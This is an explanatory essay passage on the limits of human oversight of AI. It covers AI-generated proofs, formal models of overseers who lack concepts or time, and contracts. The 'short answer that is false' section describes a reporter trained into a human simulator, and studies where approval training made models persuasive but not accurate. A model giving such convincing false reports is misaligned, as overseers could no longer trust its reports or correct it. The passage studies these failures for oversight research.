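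Some knowledge may be too awkward to put into text. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find the edges of a shape by doing calculations on each point of the image. The person would do much better with a neural network whose parts had labels such as "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". The instructions would be much shorter, because the person could use the outputs of these parts without knowing how they work.

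But a part labelled "husky" might really respond to snow, which would fit the original photographs just as well. Barnes hopes people would notice something implausible, such as the "husky" part becoming active without any input from the parts for ears, tail or coat. She doesn't claim to know how to make this work for everything a network has learned, and she describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal, not yet an algorithm.

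### When a proof is too long to survey

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could leave mathematical claims to proof-checking software. Mathematicians have already accepted some results whose proofs nobody has followed from beginning to end.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he thought, a mathematician could *survey* a proof, or go through it and see for herself that it was correct. Nobody could do this for the configurations the computer checked. People who accepted the theorem were relying partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, as they would in an experiment.

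Paul Teller replied that surveying is a way of checking a proof and not part of what makes it a proof, so computers had only given mathematicians another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had long relied on calculations, and that trusting a calculation always involves trusting whoever or whatever carried it out. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used proof-checking software to verify a version of the whole proof. His check made an error much less likely, but it didn't make the configurations easier for a person to take in.

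AI systems now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, along with formal proofs in Lean, the computer language behind the MathLib library. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. According to Quartz (2026), the ten proofs contained no "sorry", so the software had checked every step.

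On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

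Computers had checked only some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

Other mathematicians had barely begun to check the results by then. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to review a major result, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted hadn't endorsed the findings. If each of the remaining 719 manuscripts took one specialist a month to check, the whole set would take about sixty years of work.

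Checking them is also easier than understanding them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is one person's reaction to one paper, and better writing might have helped him. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since it plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

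People can sometimes absorb such results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof had inspired further work. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that mathematicians learned something from the argument that they could use elsewhere.

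### Checking that the formal statement is the right one

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether the statement means what people intended.

Suppose the bank wants a proof that the detector never blocks a payment the customer has confirmed by telephone. An engineer states this in Lean, using a field in the bank's records called "confirmed", but the bank's software fills in that field only after a payment has gone through. No blocked payment can be marked "confirmed", so the statement is true and Lean will accept the proof, even though the detector may still block payments that customers have confirmed by telephone.

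Small conventions can have the same effect. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because no natural number is negative. A formula may therefore look right to someone reading it as ordinary arithmetic but mean something else in Lean.

This is still a good way to divide the work, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. A mathematician might read one page carefully and leave ten thousand pages to the computer. But the page may use terms that rest on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means. Other people can check those definitions once and reuse them, which is a strong reason to build on a shared library. Concepts invented by an AI would not be in the library, so someone would have to understand their definitions before relying on a theorem about them.

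### Having the answer without having the concept

People depended on divided knowledge long before AI. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence for its conclusion. Each had good reasons to trust the others, and it would be odd to say nobody knew the result. An overseer could likewise have good reason to accept an answer from a debate or a tree of clerks, if the method had proved reliable on questions with known answers and its assumptions held.

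Some researchers hope for more than this. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described the aim of reaching a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge who looks up a version number doesn't reach that point, because she understands why one objection succeeds but may have no idea what the software does.

For many decisions that won't matter. If the parts fit together properly, a manager who has to release or block a payment can get the right answer without understanding the detector. But she gets an answer only to the question she asked. Suppose thieves stop testing stolen cards in shops and start testing them with one-euro donations to charity. An investigator who understands card testing may recognise the new trick the first time she sees it. The manager would have to think of asking about donations, even though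 she has a correct answer for every payment she has asked about.

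## Whether missing concepts or missing time make oversight fail

A manager who never thinks to ask about donations may release a bad payment, and so may a clerk who knows to check them but has only two minutes to search a thousand records. The mistake alone doesn't show whether the overseer lacked the concept or the time. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of both kinds of overseer, and the models make different predictions about what would help.

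### An overseer who can't pose the question

*Unawareness* means lacking a concept, so that one can't ask questions that involve it. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the share value by $20, but not whether it will happen. A potential buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. Neither knows whether there will be a lawsuit, but only the owner can ask a lawyer about it.

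In the usual model of knowledge, there is a set of possible *states* of the world, and a person knows a claim if it is true in every state she can't rule out. Economists usually also assume that when she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it. Under a common definition, a person is aware of a claim if she either knows it or knows that she doesn't know it. Everyone in the model is therefore aware of everything, so the model can't represent the buyer.

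Heifetz, Meier and Schipper solved this in *Interactive Unawareness* (2005) by using several lists of states, some more detailed than others. Suppose only two facts about a payment matter, whether the customer has enough money and whether the payment belongs to a *ring*, in which money leaves an account, passes through other accounts and comes back. The detailed list has four states, one for each combination. A simpler list has two, "enough money" and "not enough money". For someone who thinks with the simpler list, "this payment belongs to a ring" is neither true nor false in any state she considers, so she doesn't know about the ring and doesn't know that she doesn't know.

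She might still suspect that she is missing something. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo developed a logic in which a person can know that she is unaware of some facts without being able to name any of them. Such an overseer could ask, "Is there anything about this payment that I have no word for?" but she still couldn't ask about rings.

### An overseer who can't work out the answer

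The usual model also assumes, unrealistically, that people know every logical consequence of what they know, so anyone who understood multiplication would know the prime factors of RSA-2048. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposed logics for people and machines with limited reasoning. In the version that Schipper describes, each state has a list of the sentences a person is aware of. She *implicitly* knows any sentence that is true in every state she considers possible, but she *explicitly* knows it only if it is also on her list.

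The logic doesn't specify which sentences go on a person's list. One option is to include a sentence if she can work out whether it is true in the time she has. A clerk with a complete record of the day's transfers then implicitly knows whether a payment belongs to a ring, because the answer follows from the record. If tracing the money takes too long, she doesn't explicitly know, and she counts as "unaware" of the ring even though she understands what a ring is.

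Economists usually fill in the list differently, by assuming that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic claim in it. Schipper warns that this assumption is "not completely innocent", because someone may be able to think about each part but not about a very complicated combination of them. The result is absurd for the fraud detector's six million clauses. The clerk understands every clause, so she counts as aware of the whole rule. The payment record settles whether the rule applies, so she also counts as explicitly knowing the answer at once. A model with this assumption can represent a missing concept, but it treats every compositional paraphrase as usable, however long.

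Its result also depends on which claims count as basic. If "this payment belongs to a ring" is basic, a manager who has never thought of rings is unaware of them. If the basic claims are about single transfers, she counts as aware of rings, because a ring is a combination of transfers. In practice, one sentence would be enough to explain rings to her, whereas no combination of claims she understands would convey an inexpressible concept.

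In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) compare this approach with others, including one that replaces the list with a procedure for answering questions. The procedure returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and a clerk who runs out of time gets "?". They also restate an earlier theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, each approach can represent someone who knows exactly those sentences and no others, provided the models may include a person who considers no state possible.

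So we can't tell from a list of what an overseer knows at one moment whether she lacks concepts or time. We have to see how her knowledge changes when her circumstances do. *Thinking takes time*, by Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis, offers a logic suited to this, in which every step of reasoning takes time.

### One payment and two overseers

Suppose a 900-euro payment is one of twelve transfers that form a ring. The bank's records list all 1,000 transfers it made that day. Two managers, Olga and Ruth, each have two minutes to decide whether to release the payment. Olga has never thought of money going round in a circle. Ruth knows about rings, but looking up a transfer takes her five seconds, so a full search could take 83 minutes.

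| | Olga lacks the concept | Ruth lacks the time |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks | Does the customer have enough money? | Does this payment belong to a ring? |
| Message: "It belongs to a ring" | Means nothing to her | Gives her the answer, if she trusts the sender |
| Message: a definition of "ring" | Lets her ask the question | Tells her nothing new |
| Message: a list of the twelve transfers | Looks like twelve ordinary transfers | Lets her check the ring in one minute |
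| Two more hours | No change | Lets her find the ring herself |

After Olga reads the definition, she is in Ruth's position. She can ask the right question but would need 83 minutes to answer it. Anyone who saw her still releasing bad payments might conclude that the definition was useless.

The prediction that two more hours won't help Olga is too strict for real people, because the unawareness model gives her no way to form a new concept. A real manager with a free afternoon and a pencil might notice the circle, much as Leko found the winning method in his chess endgame overnight. So if extra time helps an overseer, she may have had the concept all along, or she may have used the time to form it.

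### What a contract can leave out

An overseer can sometimes avoid both problems by giving instructions in advance. Economists who study contracts, which almost never cover everything that could happen, have examined how detailed such instructions should be.

One reason is the cost of writing. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) models a contract in which the parties must pay to describe circumstances and actions. It finds that the best contract may leave two kinds of gaps: *rigidity*, where a duty doesn't depend enough on circumstances, and *discretion*, where the contract doesn't say precisely enough what someone should do. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) makes the cost of writing proportional to the amount of detail.

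Suppose each clause in the bank's instructions costs 50 euros to write. An exception for customers who confirm a payment by telephone saves the bank 4,000 euros, so the bank includes it. An exception for customers travelling on a public holiday would save only 10 euros, so the bank leaves it out. The instructions are then rigid, because clerks have to block some harmless holiday payments. The bank could instead give clerks discretion by writing "use your judgement on public holidays".

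Six million clauses would cost 300 million euros at 50 euros each. A machine can print them for almost nothing, but someone still has to read them. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that reading costs matter as much as writing costs, because each party has to decide how closely to examine the other's proposed clauses. This seems the better model for someone overseeing an AI that writes far more than she can read.

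People who are short of time can also postpone a decision. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Satisficing Contracts*, thinking takes time, and a contract may leave a future transaction unspecified and state only who has the right to decide it. A bank could similarly reserve the right to stop the detector. Its staff then wouldn't have to consider every case in advance, but somebody would still have to recognise when to use the right.

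None of these models directly covers events that nobody can describe beforehand. Maskin and Tirole prove in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that under certain conditions such events don't matter, because the parties can write the contract in terms of what they will gain and lose, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

For example, suppose the bank hires a developer to build a fraud tool next year, and neither can say yet what kinds of tool will be possible. They do foresee that one option will be worth 100,000 euros to the bank and cost the developer 40,000, and that another will be worth 70,000 and cost 20,000. The contract can require "the option with values 100,000 and 40,000", and they will find out next year which tool that is. At a price of 70,000, each side ends up 30,000 better off.

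The developer would gain by passing off the cheaper tool as the better one. She would make 50,000 euros and the bank would make nothing. The contract therefore needs a procedure that gives both sides a reason to identify the tools truthfully. Its rules can't mention any physical feature of the tools, but they can include instructions such as "build the tool that the bank proposes". Maskin and Tirole use earlier results on the design of such procedures to show that one exists.

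Maskin and Tirole's result assumes that both parties can forecast the possible gains and losses and their probabilities, and that both learn afterwards what happened. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, though in the models economists usually study, it is enough that they dislike risk. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answers Maskin and Tirole's criticism with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

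### Can an overseer just judge the outcome?

If the theorem covered AI oversight, an overseer wouldn't need the machine's concepts. She could say how good each kind of result would be for her and leave the details to the machine. The bank is partly in this position. It can reward a detector for preventing losses without understanding rings, because it usually learns within a few months which payments were fraudulent.

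But the theorem also requires the best contract to leave each party equally well off in equivalent states, meaning states in which the parties have the same preferences about what is still undecided. Maskin and Tirole point out that this condition fails in the standard model of an employer who pays a worker according to profit. An employer usually prefers more money to less whether the profit is ten thousand euros or a million, so the two states are equivalent, yet the best contract generally pays the worker different amounts in each. Someone who rewards an AI system for good results looks a lot like this employer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that her oversight will work.

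She may also never learn the outcome. When a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the owner sees a good result and rewards it. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their theorem still holds when one party learns more than the other. Even if they are right, the owner would still have lost the diamond, because this would mean only that being unable to describe events in advance adds nothing to the problems hidden information already causes.

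Judging outcomes is a good substitute for understanding if the overseer reliably learns what happened early enough to act on it. For example, a bank can refund a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked. If the first visible sign of a mistake is a disaster, rewards and penalties come too late to prevent it.

### A short answer that is false

Suppose Ruth's bank gives her a reporter for the detector, like the one proposed for the SmartVault. She asks whether the payment belongs to a ring, and it prints "No". She knows all the words and can read the answer in a second, but it is false. The true answer, "Yes", would have been just as short. Ruth has the concept and the time, so neither model explains this failure.

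The failure could come from the way the bank trained the reporter. With correct labels, the direct translator and the human simulator score the same, as in the SmartVault's easy cases. But suppose the trainers labelled 10,000 payments and missed a well-hidden ring in 100 of them. The direct translator reports what the detector has found, so it contradicts 100 labels and scores 9,900. The human simulator makes the same mistakes as the trainers and scores 10,000, so training favours it.

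Removing the trainers' mistakes only makes the direct translator and the human simulator score equally again. Which one training produces then depends on which is easier to find. The translator has to connect the detector's internal patterns to human words, which may get harder as the patterns get stranger. The simulator needs a good model of what people believe, however strange the detector is. A high score is therefore poor evidence of honesty, though this doesn't prove that training will produce the simulator.

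Ruth can't tell the reporters apart by reading their answers. They differ only on payments where the truth differs from what she would believe, and on those the simulator's answer is the one that looks right to her. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, a question-answering procedure is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when the person's information establishes that the answer is yes. Without a reporter, Ruth would have got "?" and known that she didn't know, but an unsound reporter takes away that warning.

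### Changing one thing at a time

The bank could find out which problem it has by testing its staff on payments whose status it already knows. One group would work as usual, and each of the other groups would work with one change.

| Change | If staff lack the concept | If staff lack time or memory | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time with the same material | Little gain, unless they discover the concept | Large gain | Little gain, unless they can check the report against records |
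| Records sorted by sender, with no new terms | Little gain | Gain, if searching or losing their place was the problem | Little gain, unless they can check the report against records |
| A lesson on rings | Gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| An independently checked report, equally long and in the same words | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |

An experiment can easily change two things at once by accident. A lesson takes time, so the other groups should have an equally long lesson on something irrelevant. Sorting the records under the heading "possible rings" also teaches people the concept. If a checked report is also shorter, it saves time, so an improvement wouldn't show that the old report was false.

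Testing one change at a time can also miss a problem with two causes. Suppose staff like Olga make the right decision on 50% of the test payments. With the lesson alone they might reach 52%, and with extra time alone 53%, because they need both. The bank would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If no single change helps much, the bank should test them in pairs.

The checked report is the hardest of the four to arrange. Someone has to trace the transfers without relying on the reporter. The test also has to include rings that the trainers would have missed, because a human simulator gives true answers wherever people already believe the truth. The bank could create such rings with its own money and not tell the trainers.

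### Readers with a deadline

Nobody seems to have run all four tests together, but several studies come close to one of them. In 2022 Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues released QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles several thousand words long. People who had time to read the text answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while people working to a tight time limit could answer only about half. The stories and articles were written for ordinary readers, so this is good evidence that a lack of time alone can make people fail.

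Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) then used these texts to study advice. They gave people who hadn't read the whole text an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments didn't make people's choices more accurate, but extracts that a person had selected from the text did. The kind of help therefore matters for readers who are short of time.

Later results were more encouraging. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges who couldn't read the text were right 84% of the time after a debate between two human experts, and 74% of the time after talking to one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In both experiments the researchers hid the text instead of setting a deadline for reading it. This is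 a convenient way to simulate a text that is too long, but more time wouldn't have let these judges read it.

The study most relevant to false reports is by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024). They trained language models on human approval, or a stand-in for it, then asked people to judge the models' answers within about three to ten minutes. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. This is the selection effect that the reporter argument predicts, although the models were answering questions about texts and code, not reporting on their own internal states. Because everyone had a time limit, the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have caught with a full day.

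### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The more recent evidence comes from workplaces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

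By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
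| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if she had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, and He and colleagues conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck.

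Their data fit other explanations too. Reviewers may have commented less because they trusted the automated reviews, or because they had less to object to. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes without a person. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Reviewers may have been busy or found the code harder to understand. The researchers didn't test what reviewers understood or vary how long they had.

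It is also unclear how much harm the thinner reviews did. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss some defects and the work of maintaining the code later. The study also covered only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

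The study is weak evidence about strange machine concepts, because AI wrote the code in programming languages that people designed, to build products that people had asked for. A reviewer who didn't understand a change could probably have worked it out in an afternoon. The results show how quickly careful human reading can become scarce even when the code contains no unfamiliar concepts.

### Thirty minutes with an AI agent

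*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) looked directly at what people understood. The researchers gave each of 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and the same AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data had no record of who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

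The agent tended to make a mistake called *label leakage*. Suppose it labels anyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as "leaving", then trains a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model only has to recover the agent's own definition, so its accuracy will look excellent, often above 90%, but won't measure how well it predicts who will really leave.

Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of these models had label leakage. None of the 11 people noticed. Seven of them rated themselves novices in data science, and four rated themselves experts. Only two people showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

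Missing concepts could explain many of the novices' failures. One designer told the researchers that she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading, which didn't seem to help her. Another spent the whole session asking the agent questions, built almost nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the details of the method. On questions about their own work, novices averaged 22% and experts 51%.

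Time probably mattered too. The company's original version of the task, used in hiring, allowed several days. One expert handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. The seven people who understood their work best finished 30% of the task on average, while the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score finished 76%. But everyone had the same 30 minutes, so the study doesn't show how much an extra hour would have helped. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

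Participants then did two shorter exercises without AI. In one, they reviewed a flawed analysis that reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, but explained it as if it were a meaningful negative correlation. Nobody caught this error. But 70% noticed that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use a certain tool, a mistake the text stated openly. The participants seem to have relied on the words without checking them against the numbers. If so, a short false report could easily mislead people, even when the figures it describes are on the same page.

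A simple follow-up could test whether the novices lacked a concept or time. The researchers could give some novices one sentence on leakage ("check that the model isn't predicting something from its own ingredients"), others two more hours, and a third group both. If the sentence alone were enough, the novices would have been missing a concept that takes only one sentence to describe.

All these studies share a limit that larger samples wouldn't remove. The researchers could count only mistakes they understood, so every mistake they counted involved a concept that some people already had. If an AI's work contained an error that no human concept captures, the graders would miss it along with the participants and mark the work as correct.
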